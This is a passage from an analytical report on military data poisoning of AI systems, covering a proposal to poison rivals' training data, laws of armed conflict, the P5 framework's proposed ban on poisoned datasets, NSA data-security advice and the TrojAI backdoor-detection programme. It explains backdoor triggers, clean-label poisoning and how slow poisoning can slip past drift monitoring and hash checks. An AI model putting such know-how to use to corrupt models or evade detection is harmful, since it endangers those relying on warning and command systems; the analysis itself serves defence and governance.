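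This argument is sound when poisoning replaces a strike that would otherwise take place. But Conti proposes to start poisoning in peacetime, when the usual alternative is to leave the rival's systems alone. He would also combine poisoning with camouflage and decoys, and his plan does not rule out bombing the same systems later.

Corrupted targeting software can also lead to deaths that are harder to trace. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that failures in these tools can cause misidentified targets, more civilian casualties or unintended escalation, even where a human is formally in control. Unlike a bombed computer, a poisoned model keeps producing recommendations. If a rival's model can no longer tell an American armoured vehicle from a bus, the rival's forces may fire at buses.

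Evidence about escalation is mixed. Kunertova describes a workshop in Washington where experts considered how NATO should respond to an imagined AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region. They ranked diplomacy and electronic warfare first, then kinetic strikes, with cyber operations below those. This suggests that people do not always see digital sabotage as the milder choice. But the drones in the scenario were already attacking, so shooting them down would have looked like self-defence. Kunertova also concludes that escalation depends on the target, the physical damage and the casualties. By that standard, poisoning a conventional logistics model would probably be safer than bombing its data centre, but poisoning a missile-warning system could set off a crisis because of the target alone.

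### Mutual sabotage as deterrence

Fujimoto and Benz describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a way to keep rivals in check. Each state would hold back from an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name copies mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower should start a nuclear war because neither could win one. Conti, by contrast, wants to weaken a rival's forces before a battle.

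Data poisoning is a poor tool for this kind of deterrence. Fujimoto and Benz quote the historians Freedman and Michaels, who write that deterrence "depends on how threats are communicated and understood". But poisoning depends on secrecy. A state that announced which dataset it could corrupt would prompt the owner to check or replace it. A vague threat would preserve secrecy, but the rival couldn't judge whether to believe it. The state making the threat might not know whether its poisoning had worked. Openly disabling a data centre would send a clearer message.

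Nuclear deterrence also relies on weapons that survive a first strike, so neither side has to use them early. But access to a rival's training data may not last, because an insider can change jobs and a developer can lock a dataset. States that relied on poisoning would therefore be tempted to plant it long before any dispute arose. If a rival discovered the poisoning during a crisis, the discovery could start the conflict that the poisoning was meant to prevent.

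Fear of sabotage could still do some good, because a government that expects rivals to poison its data has a reason to keep its rule-based launch detectors and its human analysts. It can learn about this risk from the published experiments, without anyone corrupting a real warning system.

### When corrupting data counts as an attack

Conti acknowledges that the law of armed conflict applies only during armed conflict, but he proposes following its principles in peacetime as a matter of policy. He discusses three of them: distinction, proportionality and military necessity. His proposal avoids the difficult question of whether the law restricts poisoning in war. A government can also abandon a policy much more easily than a legal duty.

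Many rules that protect civilians cover only "attacks", which the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Changing a label in a dataset is not violent in itself, so lawyers look at the consequences. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by an international group of experts, counts a cyber operation as an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

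By that test, corrupting a model so that it directs weapons at the wrong people could be an attack, while making a supply model slightly less efficient would not. Corrupting a missile-warning model so that it fails to detect missiles is a harder case. Most of the Tallinn experts who accepted loss of function as damage required that the repair involve replacing physical parts, but a developer can retrain a poisoned model on the same computers. France counts an operation as an attack if a system stops providing its service, even temporarily, so disabling the warning model in this way would probably qualify.

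States also disagree about whether data is an "object" that the law can protect. Israel has said that only tangible things are objects, whereas France extends protection to civilian content such as banking and medical records. If Israel is right, the ban on attacking civilian objects does not cover a civilian dataset itself, although the law still protects the people a corrupted model might hurt.

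Supporters of poisoning can point out that the law of war has long allowed ruses, including camouflage, decoys and false information. Parking dummy launchers where a satellite will photograph them is a traditional ruse, even if a foreign model later learns from the pictures. But the law forbids perfidy, which includes killing or wounding an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. If a state trained a rival's model to classify the state's own tanks as ambulances and then attacked with them, that would look close to perfidy. However, perfidy involves betraying an adversary's confidence, and lawyers have not settled how the rule applies when the deception targets a machine.

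### Distinction and precautions

Distinction requires armed forces to aim only at military objectives and forbids attacks whose effects they cannot limit to those objectives. Conti would meet this requirement by corrupting systems such as a surveillance model that identifies military vehicles, and avoiding those that support civilian infrastructure. This approach is plausible for a dataset that only an army uses. But an attacker who poisons a public dataset cannot control who else trains on it, even if the intended target is military. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and a planner cannot weigh that harm without some idea of how many civilian systems will train on the poisoned data.

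Conti's advice to use narrow triggers would count as a precaution, though he does not discuss precautions separately. Under Additional Protocol I, those planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and choose methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The protocol also requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, a duty that may apply even if poisoning is not an attack.

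The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to meet, because once a developer has copied a poisoned dataset and trained a model on it, the attacker cannot withdraw the poison without admitting what it did. A cautious reading of the rules would therefore limit poisoning to data that the attacker has good reason to think will stay in military hands, and would require the attacker to record every change. The law on landmines already requires armies to record where they lay mines so that someone can clear them after the war, but no equivalent rule exists for poisoned data.

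## The proposed ban on creating and distributing poisoned datasets

The *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) asks the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to "ensure no deliberate creation and distribution of poisoned datasets", among other things. These states, known as the P5, are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, wrote the policy brief with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. It was published in the same year that Conti proposed poisoning rivals' training data. No government appears to have adopted the proposed ban.

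### The Normandy dialogue

The framework grew out of the Normandy P5 Initiative, an unofficial dialogue that ran from 2022 to 2024 between experts from the five countries. The Strategic Foresight Group organised it with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, and the Future of Life Institute helped pay for it. The organisers took inspiration from a 2019 manifesto in which Nobel Peace laureates and others called for the phased elimination of weapons of mass destruction. They held four roundtables in Normandy and Geneva, met online several times and consulted the P5's disarmament ambassadors.

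The dialogue began with catastrophic risks in general and gradually narrowed to AI in NC3. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) summarises an online meeting in June 2024 at which the experts raised concerns about data quality and integrity. They also thought any agreement to limit AI in nuclear systems would be difficult in the current political climate. The P5 had not even agreed on a joint statement that humans would remain responsible for decisions to use nuclear weapons. The experts attributed the governments' caution to secrecy, competition, a belief that the technology was immature and, in some cases, denial of any risk.

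The last roundtable took place in Geneva in early December 2024, and the organisers' accounts of it differ. The framework, dated 5 February 2025, contains the ban on poisoned datasets. Two days later the Geneva centre published the co-convenors' summary, *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), which does not include the ban. Its closest suggestion is that each country protect its AI systems from hacking and manipulation. The co-convenors add that the experts expressed several conflicting views and that the summary is "not a consensus document". The Strategic Foresight Group's short account from the time, *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024), does not mention the ban either. Somebody may have suggested it at the roundtable, but there is no evidence that experts from the five countries agreed to it.

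The two February documents also differ on whether nuclear systems should use neural networks at all. One of the experts' key observations in the Geneva summary is that neural networks are too unpredictable for any military system, especially a nuclear one. If the P5 followed that advice, their nuclear systems would have little training data for anyone to poison. The framework allows "probabilistic AI" to detect threats if people can compare its output with another source, so the risk that the ban on poisoned datasets is meant to reduce would remain.

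### The clause among the framework's other measures

The ban appears under the heading "Prohibition on Offensive AI Capacities". The text under that heading starts with a general commitment that the parties would not develop, deploy or use AI in NC3 systems to harm, disrupt or break into another party's nuclear capabilities, and then lists four specific commitments.

- The parties would not use AI to falsify data in NC3 systems about the status or readiness of nuclear forces.
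- They would ensure that nobody deliberately creates and distributes poisoned datasets.
- They would not carry out cyberattacks on NC3 systems or on the channels that leaders use in a crisis.
- They would avoid AI that might start a pre-emptive strike by itself because it predicted an attack.

The first commitment concerns the live data in a rival's system and the second its training data, so neither could replace the other.

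The framework also proposes voluntary measures that each country could take alone, including regular audits of AI in NC3, stronger cybersecurity, crisis exercises and research into "redundant algorithms" that do the same task but learn from different datasets. Redundant algorithms are the best of these measures for protecting against poisoning, because they would still help if a rival broke its promise, as long as the same poisoned data had not reached both datasets.

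The Future of Life Institute and its co-authors acknowledge that agreement would be hard and list ten obstacles, including mutual distrust, the secrecy of NC3 and governments' uncertainty about how they will use AI. They suggest starting with a political declaration by the five leaders, which the UN Security Council could endorse and other nuclear states could later join.

### What counts as "poisoned" and "deliberate"

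The framework does not define a poisoned dataset. A definition could depend on what the data contains, what it does to a model, or why somebody made it.

A definition of poisoned datasets based on content might cover any dataset with false labels or altered pictures. That would be too broad, because ordinary datasets contain many labelling mistakes. The definition would also miss clean-label poisoning, where every label looks correct, and the lists of numbers that passed one model's preference for owls to another model.

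If the test for poisoning were a file's effect on a model, the same file could be poisoned for one developer and harmless for another. The examples Clarke and colleagues planted produced a backdoor only in combination with clean examples, so an inspector who looked only at the planted file could not have predicted the backdoor.

A test of purpose works better. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine. A similar rule for data would ban datasets made to corrupt another state's model but allow those made to test a defence. However, purpose is the hardest of the three to prove.

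The word "deliberate" has the same problem. It clearly excludes an analyst who mistakes a decoy for a launcher, but it is less clear whether it covers the Pravda network. If accused of using the network to poison language models, Russia could reply that the sites merely republish news. Requiring proof of intent to corrupt a particular model would excuse almost anyone who denied that intent. But a ban on all false statements online would be unworkable, and governments could use it to justify censoring foreign reporting as poison.

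### Who and what the clause would cover

The verb "ensure" could make this commitment broader than the neighbouring ones, which describe what the parties themselves would not do. A promise to ensure that there are no poisoned datasets could also oblige a government to stop its companies and citizens from making them.

On that broad reading, the clause would ban some useful work, including the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues made for their experiments and the poisoned tank pictures that Liezenga and colleagues made for theirs. The US standards agency NIST has also published collections of deliberately backdoored models so that researchers can practise finding the backdoors. Artists would have reason to object too, because the clause would cover pictures altered with Nightshade, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024. Nightshade makes slight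 changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it without permission learns something wrong, such as drawing a cat when asked for a dog. This is data poisoning by any normal definition, but it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

On a narrow reading, the clause would bind only government agencies. This would protect researchers and artists but let a state use a contractor or a friendly media company to create or distribute poisoned datasets. The UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace offer a middle option, under which a state should not knowingly allow others to use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts.

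Decoys would probably fall outside the clause. A state that parks a dummy launcher where a satellite will photograph it has not created or distributed a dataset, since foreign analysts take the picture and label it themselves. The clause would be much more likely to apply if the state published a dataset of pictures of its dummies, labelled as real launchers, for foreign developers to download.

Another gap is poisoned data aimed at conventional forces. The general undertaking mentions only nuclear capabilities, so a state could argue that it remains free to corrupt a rival's tank-recognition model, as Conti proposes. Governments might prefer this limit because a narrow promise is easier to sign. But where nuclear and conventional forces share data, poisoning meant for the conventional side could also mislead a nuclear commander.

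The general undertaking also has a drafting fault. It restricts the parties' use of "AI applications in NC3 systems", but an agency can poison a rival's training data without using AI in an NC3 system. It could post pictures on a website or bribe a labeller, and the AI that malfunctions would be the victim's. Treaty lawyers would have to rewrite the undertaking before it could support the ban listed under it.

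### Making, distributing and using

The clause mentions creating and distributing poisoned data but not using it to corrupt a model. These three acts would need different rules.

| Act prohibited | What the ban would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Stops a state from preparing poison in advance | Catches defensive research; almost impossible to check |
| Distributing | Protects public archives and the civilians who use them | Misses an insider who changes data where it is stored |
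| Using | Covers corruption by any method | The victim may not notice for years |

Making poisoned data leaves very little to find. Satellites can detect missile silos, but the 250 documents that gave language models a backdoor would take up less than two megabytes and fit on any phone.

Banning distribution is more useful in practice than banning creation, because nobody can recall poisoned data once other developers, including civilian ones, have copied it. Researchers could still publish poisoned datasets if they labelled them clearly.

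The clause does not quite prohibit what a nuclear state presumably fears most, the corruption of its own warning system. If a foreign agent deleted genuine records from a missile-warning dataset, as in the example of the concrete photographs, it would be hard to say that the agent had created or distributed anything. The clause also refers only to datasets, so it does not cover a state that supplies a finished model containing a backdoor. And because "and" joins the two verbs, a government could claim that it is allowed to create a poisoned dataset as long as it doesn't distribute it.

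A better clause would prohibit parties from corrupting, or helping others corrupt, the data or models that another party uses for nuclear warning, command or decision support. It would not ban making poisoned data. Leaving out that ban would lose little, since no one could verify compliance, and would remove the threat to research.

### Detecting a breach and proving who did it

The framework acknowledges that verification would be "particularly difficult" because algorithms, unlike missiles, are invisible. The Strategic Foresight Group also wrote that robust verification did not look practical in the short term. Inspectors can count missiles at a declared base, but to confirm that a state is not poisoning anyone's data, they would have to search its intelligence agencies' computers, which no government would allow.

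Enforcement would therefore depend mostly on the victim, who would have to notice that a model was misbehaving, trace the fault to the training data, show that it was not an accident, and identify both the culprit and the government behind it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a victim has a 20% chance of finding the poison, then a 50% chance of showing that somebody planted it deliberately, and then a 40% chance of identifying the state responsible. The chance of a successful accusation is

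0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4%

If a state gains B from poisoning and loses C when a victim proves the breach, the threat of exposure deters it only when

0.04 × C > B

so the penalty would have to be more than 25 times the gain. Diplomatic embarrassment is unlikely to be that costly, at least compared with an advantage in war.

A victim might also prefer to keep quiet. Accusing a rival would reveal that the victim's warning system had a serious fault, and publishing the evidence could show the rival which data the system uses and how the victim found the tampering. The rival could then hide its next attempt better.

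There would usually be some evidence of who poisoned a dataset. An outsider who plants pictures on the web has to register a domain or rent a server, and an insider leaves a trail in the access logs. Good provenance records would shorten the list of suspects. The backdoor might also be a clue. If a model fails to recognise only one country's new launcher, that country is an obvious suspect, although a third country could have planted the backdoor to frame it.

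Investigators have sometimes been able to attribute cyberattacks. In December 2020, they discovered that someone had hidden malicious code in updates to network software from the American company SolarWinds, which gave the intruders access to several US government departments. Four months later, the United States publicly blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, which denied it. Investigators could take apart the malicious code and study its communications with the intruders' servers. A poisoned model is harder to investigate because it contains no separate malicious program and never has to contact whoever poisoned it.

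### What states have already accepted

The closest existing rule is a voluntary UN norm on cyber security. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including the P5, agreed on 11 such norms, and the General Assembly called on every member state to follow them. The relevant norm asks states to take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of supply chains and to try to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions" in information technology. A successor group explained in 2021 that hidden functions include backdoors.

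A backdoor that a model learned from poisoned data fits this wording fairly well, although the diplomats were presumably thinking of conventional software. The P5 have therefore accepted a general principle with a similar aim to the proposed ban. It is weaker than the ban because it asks states only to seek to prevent hidden functions, and because it is unsettled whether a collection of training data counts as a technology product. Russia had also accepted the norm five years before the SolarWinds operation, which suggests that voluntary principles have limited effect.

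Governments' promises about AI and nuclear weapons have mostly concerned human control.

| Commitment | Who accepted it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper for the NPT review conference, July 2022 | France, the UK and the US | Human control of actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | More than 60 countries, including France, Pakistan, the UK and the US | The same wording |
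| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | China and the US | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |

REAIM is a series of international summits on responsible military AI. China attended the 2024 summit but did not endorse the Blueprint, according to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a paper from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The Blueprint covers actions that inform a decision, which could include the work of analysts and their software. The Biden–Xi statement, which China and the United States agreed on two months after the summit, is narrower. It mentions only the decision itself, so it would allow AI to prepare everything the leader reads.

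Even the broader wording would not stop anyone from poisoning the data a warning is based on. The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes the related criticism that it is unclear what meaningful human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to question them.

Diplomats have had trouble agreeing even on human control. The United States included the human-control wording in the first version of a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, then dropped it by November because allies thought the subject needed more discussion. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain one reason for the difficulty in a second SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. Officials from countries without nuclear weapons worried that insisting on human control might make a human decision to use the weapons seem legitimate.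 They could raise the same objection to a ban on poisoning nuclear data, since it would protect the operation of nuclear arsenals.

Russia has not joined any of the three commitments in the table. The commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which is a judgement about today's technology rather than a commitment about the future.

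The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. A draft that sponsors submitted to the UN mentioned the possible consequences of bias in datasets, which can result from carelessness as easily as from an attack. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee passed two more texts. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the one on military AI in general received 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The one on AI in nuclear command had less support, with 115 votes to 8 and 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the nuclear text on 1 December as *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Such resolutions are recommendations, and the United States and Russia,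 which have the largest nuclear arsenals, had opposed this one.

### The conferences of 2026

Governments had a chance to go further at the NPT review conference in New York in April and May 2026, but the references to human control disappeared as the final document was revised. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the first draft mentioned human control over nuclear weapons and measures against "interference in communications and command and control". That phrase could have covered some kinds of data poisoning. The second revision still called for human control "at all times" and for steps to reduce the risks of AI. According to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026), the third revision, which the conference president circulated a day before the end, replaced all this with a general reference to "discussions on risks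 and benefits associated with emerging technologies".

InDepthNews (2026), in a strongly opinionated article, reports that only Russia had objected to the wording on AI in earlier drafts. The wording was removed, but the president still withdrew the fourth revision without a vote, chiefly because the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran that Iran would not accept, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement, and the next is not due until 2031. AI did not cause the failure, but the drafting history shows that at least one nuclear power objected to even a general sentence about human control.

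Other talks in 2026 were not much more successful. In November, UN negotiations on autonomous weapons produced an agreement to hold more talks. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. On 4 December, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep the weapons under human control and warned against bringing AI into nuclear command. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

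### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that reduces mistrust between states. It usually requires less agreement than a ban. The framework and the Geneva summary both propose a quick way for the P5 to contact each other if an AI system malfunctions or a government doubts its output. If poisoned data caused a false warning, a call to the supposed attacker might reveal that the warning was false, but the country that received it would have to decide within minutes whether to believe the answer.

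The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if they saw signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. Officials could extend this agreement to signs of tampering with training data. A state that suspected poisoning would then at least have an agreed way to raise the matter privately, without first proving who did it.

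Su and colleagues draw on another American–Soviet agreement, the 1972 accord on incidents at sea, which set rules for dangerous encounters between the two navies. They think blanket bans on military AI capabilities are unlikely because states want the advantages, and suggest regulating behaviour instead. A rule against corrupting nuclear warning data would fit this approach because it would restrict what states do to each other without limiting which AI they may own.

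Earlier arms-control treaties also protected a rival's sources of information. Starting in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance, or to deliberately hide things from them in ways that impeded verification. Both governments accepted this because each needed reliable data about the other. New START, the last U.S.-Russian treaty with such a rule, expired in February 2026.

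At the June 2024 meeting, the experts suggested research into privacy-enhancing technology, which lets people analyse data without seeing all of it. States could, in principle, use it to compare some records of missile tests or warning events and look for discrepancies without handing over the originals. Nobody has shown that nuclear rivals would trust such a system. A state that staged a misleading test would also contribute misleading records.

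### Fail-safe reviews

A state can also look for weaknesses in its own systems without anyone's permission. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that account for AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system behaved largely as its designers intended and that testing would reveal most faults. It warns that AI may have made both assumptions unsafe, and backdoors are a clear example.

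Su and colleagues recommend that any future review, like the American one of 2022, consider technical failures of AI models and threats to information security. For data poisoning, reviewers could ask who supplied each training set, who could change it, and whether the force has kept a tested older model. They could also check whether two supposedly independent warning systems were trained on the same examples.

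Reviews work against accidents as well as attacks, and they do not depend on a rival's honesty. They can also reassure other countries if governments announce that they have taken place. But outsiders must take the announcement on trust, because the findings will be secret.

### Proposals on data and a draft code of conduct

Most military AI diplomacy has paid little attention to data. *Bytes and Battles* (CIGI, 2024), by Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls data a severely underexplored subject and lists data poisoning among the concerns. It divides data handling into stages such as collection, cleaning, labelling, storage, transfer and deletion, and rules or checks could apply at each stage. For example, security during storage should prevent theft and poisoning.

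They also look for lessons in civilian law. Europe's data-protection regulation allows exceptions for defence and national security, but each must be necessary and proportionate, so armed forces do not get a general exemption. A military's own data rules could likewise require commanders to justify any training set that did not go through the usual checks.

UNIDIR has also proposed voluntary guidelines for companies. Its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* covers design, data practices, testing and maintenance after delivery. This fills part of the gap in the P5 proposal, which barely covers private suppliers. Neither project would restrain a government that wanted to attack someone else's data, but both could make such an attack harder.

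An informal American and Chinese effort is closer to the Normandy dialogue. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, brought together experts from the United States, China, Europe and Latin America for two years of private consultations. The experts included academics and former officials with experience in the military, diplomacy, intelligence and weapons design. *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* describes the aim as finding common ground before AI becomes too widespread for limits to be practical.

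According to the centre's release note, *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, the consultation produced a draft code, and the participants agreed that considering such restrictions could make AI-enabled weapons safer and accidental escalation less likely. They supported only considering limits, and they could not commit their governments. Still, the code shows that American and Chinese specialists can draft such rules together when they are not representing official positions.

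### Is a ban worth having if nobody can verify it?

Sceptics of the ban have plenty of evidence. The P5 have not managed a joint statement on human control, which is an easier promise because each of them can keep it without giving up an advantage. Poisoning is cheap, secret and potentially useful in a war, and a state that broke the ban would probably escape punishment. A ban could also do harm if officials trusted it and relaxed their checks on data, or if a vague definition led governments to accuse each other over honest mistakes. Some experts cited by Su and colleagues already consider human-control commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" when they lack supporting benchmarks and rules.

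The Biological Weapons Convention is the sceptics' strongest historical example. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

But the convention also shows how an unverifiable rule can help. It made germ warfare illegitimate, so the Soviet programme had to stay hidden, and defectors who revealed it were exposing a breach of a treaty. A rule against poisoning nuclear data would similarly give a lawyer inside an intelligence agency a reason to object, and an engineer a reason to report the operation. Suppose 50 people know about it and each has a 1% chance a year of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

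1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40%

which is ten times the 4% chance of a successful accusation in the earlier example. The 1% is a guess, and a small team would be much safer from exposure. But insiders are more likely to speak out if their government has publicly promised not to do what it is doing.

States also make unverifiable promises when it suits them. No foreign inspector can confirm that China or the United States keeps a human in control of nuclear decisions, yet both countries' presidents pledged to do so. They may have thought it useful to tell their own armed forces, as well as each other, where the limit was. Every nuclear state also has a selfish reason to obey the ban, because poisoning a rival's warning system endangers the attacker too. It would not have that reason if the target were the rival's tanks.

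On balance, a narrow promise not to corrupt the data or models behind another state's nuclear warning and command systems is better than a broad ban on all poisoned datasets, as long as no government treats the promise as a substitute for protecting its own data. A broad ban would be harder to agree on, would threaten legitimate research and would be no easier to enforce. Before anyone makes such a promise, the P5 could agree on a definition of data poisoning. They already have a shared glossary of nuclear terms, which both the framework and the Geneva summary propose extending to AI.

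## Supply-chain controls and tests for poisoned models

Nobody can verify a promise not to poison data, so a nuclear state has to protect its own models whatever agreements its rivals have signed. It can guard the training data and test the finished model for signs of poisoning.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which helps to protect the government's most sensitive networks, published *AI Data Security*, which gives detailed, non-binding advice on guarding AI data. The NSA wrote it with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, a legal category that covers military command and control.

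### What each control stops and misses

| Control | Attack it stops | Attack it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources | Poison from anonymous websites and unknown contributors | Bad data that a respected supplier passes on unknowingly |
| Provenance records | Changes that nobody recorded | False data with a correctly recorded origin |
| Cryptographic hashes | Swapping a file after publication | Poison already in the file when the publisher hashed it |
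| Digital signatures | Forged datasets and unauthorised revisions | Changes by a dishonest person with a valid key |
| Access limits | Tampering by outsiders and by staff with no need to edit | Tampering by an approved labeller or engineer |
| Monitoring | Sudden changes in the data or in performance | Slow poisoning, or a backdoor that nobody has triggered |

The NSA wants developers to use authoritative sources where possible and to log the path that data takes through a system. The log should be an append-only ledger, in which people can add entries but not change or delete old ones. If investigators later find that a labelling contractor was dishonest, they can look up every example the contractor handled and retrain the model without them. The ledger records who supplied a picture, but it can't show whether a launcher in the picture was real.

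A digital signature ties a version of a file to the holder of a secret key. The NSA wants the owner to sign the original dataset and each person who revises it to sign the revision. This stops an outsider from passing off a forged version as genuine, but it doesn't help if someone tampers with the file before it is signed. In the SolarWinds operation, intruders inserted malicious code into an update before the company signed it.

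Access limits keep most people away from the data and make it harder for an attacker to learn what a dataset contains, but whoever labels the images still needs access.

Monitoring can also mistake a slow attack for drift, the ordinary change in data over time. The NSA suggests telling them apart by the speed of the change, since gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but Kravchik and colleagues got false sensor readings past their water-plant detectors by changing the readings in small steps. An operator following the NSA's advice would probably put those changes down to drift.

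### A hash that passes a poisoned file

Suppose a publisher releases the vehicle pictures from the earlier example with a list of their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. A developer downloads one picture, computes its hash and compares it with the list. The hashes in this example are invented.

| What happened to the picture | Hash on the list | Hash of the download | Developer's decision |
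|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Accept, correctly |
| An attacker swapped it after publication | 7c1e… | b930… | Reject, correctly |
| The contributor sent in a poisoned picture | b930… | b930… | Accept, wrongly |
| An attacker swapped it and edited the list | b930… | b930… | Accept, wrongly |

A signature on the list would prevent the last mistake, because the attacker could not sign the edited version. No cryptographic tool prevents the third, because the contributor painted a yellow square on the launcher before photographing it. The publisher hashed and signed a picture that was already poisoned, and every later check passes because nobody has altered it since.

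A signed hash of the complete list of files would expose the deletions in the concrete example if the owner made it before they occurred, but hashes of single files would not. The NSA recommends checking the database's certificate at the start of each training run. If the check fails, the developer should stop training and audit the whole database.

### Weak points in the advice

The NSA concedes that hashes do not solve the problem of data crawled from the open web. A web page has no official original to hash, and it can change completely between visits for innocent reasons. The NSA therefore advises organisations not to use such data unless they can check it thoroughly. Anyone who buys a large language model uses web data indirectly, so the NSA wants the model's developer to certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data, although a developer who had never looked for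 poison could honestly certify this.

For web data, the NSA suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many sites, since an attacker would then have to corrupt many of them. This would stop an attacker who had bought a single lapsed domain, but it might favour the Pravda network, which publishes the same claims on well over a hundred sites. A developer would have to establish who runs the sites before counting them as independent sources.

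The NSA recommends adding clean data so that it outnumbers a small amount of poison and the model "forgets" the poisoned examples. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues undercut this advice for backdoors, though it still holds for attacks that try to make a model worse overall.

### Filtering the data before training

A developer who can't trust the data's origin can still check the data itself for poisoned examples. The NSA recommends anomaly detection before training, to find and remove examples that differ statistically from the rest. AutoDetect, the Dutch method for finding odd patches in pictures, is a specialised form of this filtering.

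The program that learns a sensor's normal reading shows what a filter can do. Honest readings averaged 10, and planting readings of 30 as a tenth of the data moved the learned value to 12. If a filter deletes everything above 13, the attacker can plant nothing higher than that, and the program learns

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 13 = 10.3

The filter cut the error from 2 to 0.3. It would do much less against a backdoor, because the planted examples must contain the trigger but can otherwise look ordinary.

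Filtering has a particular drawback in nuclear work because it can remove rare records that the model needs. The most valuable records in a missile-warning dataset may be a handful of tests on unusual trajectories, which an anomaly detector would flag. If the developer deletes them automatically, the model may fail on the next missile that flies an unusual trajectory, even though nobody poisoned the data. Flagged records should therefore go to an analyst who can check them against another source.

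### TrojAI and the search for backdoors in finished models

An organisation that buys a finished model usually cannot see its training data, so it has to examine the model itself. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI to develop tests for poisoned models. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but treats anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian.

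*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results. The standards agency NIST trained collections of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and kept the test models secret. Research teams submitted software to detect which models had backdoors, and their scores went on a public leaderboard. The contests covered image recognition, language, cybersecurity and models that learn by trial and error.

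The teams settled on two main methods. The first, weight analysis, checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has similar models known to be clean or poisoned. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger. In simplified notation, the tester picks a suspect label t, such as "lorry", and searches for one small change δ that pushes many clean pictures x towards that label:

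choose δ to minimise the sum of L(f(x + δ), t) over all x, plus λ × size(δ)

Here f(x + δ) is the model's output for the changed picture, L is the loss, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. A clean model might need changes across the whole picture before it labels every launcher a lorry. If a small yellow square is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the contests, although it takes far more computation.

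The search is much harder in language models, because a trigger can be any combination of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible three-token triggers. Detectors use shortcuts instead of trying them all, but a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say that traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. The programme covered only models with up to about seven billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

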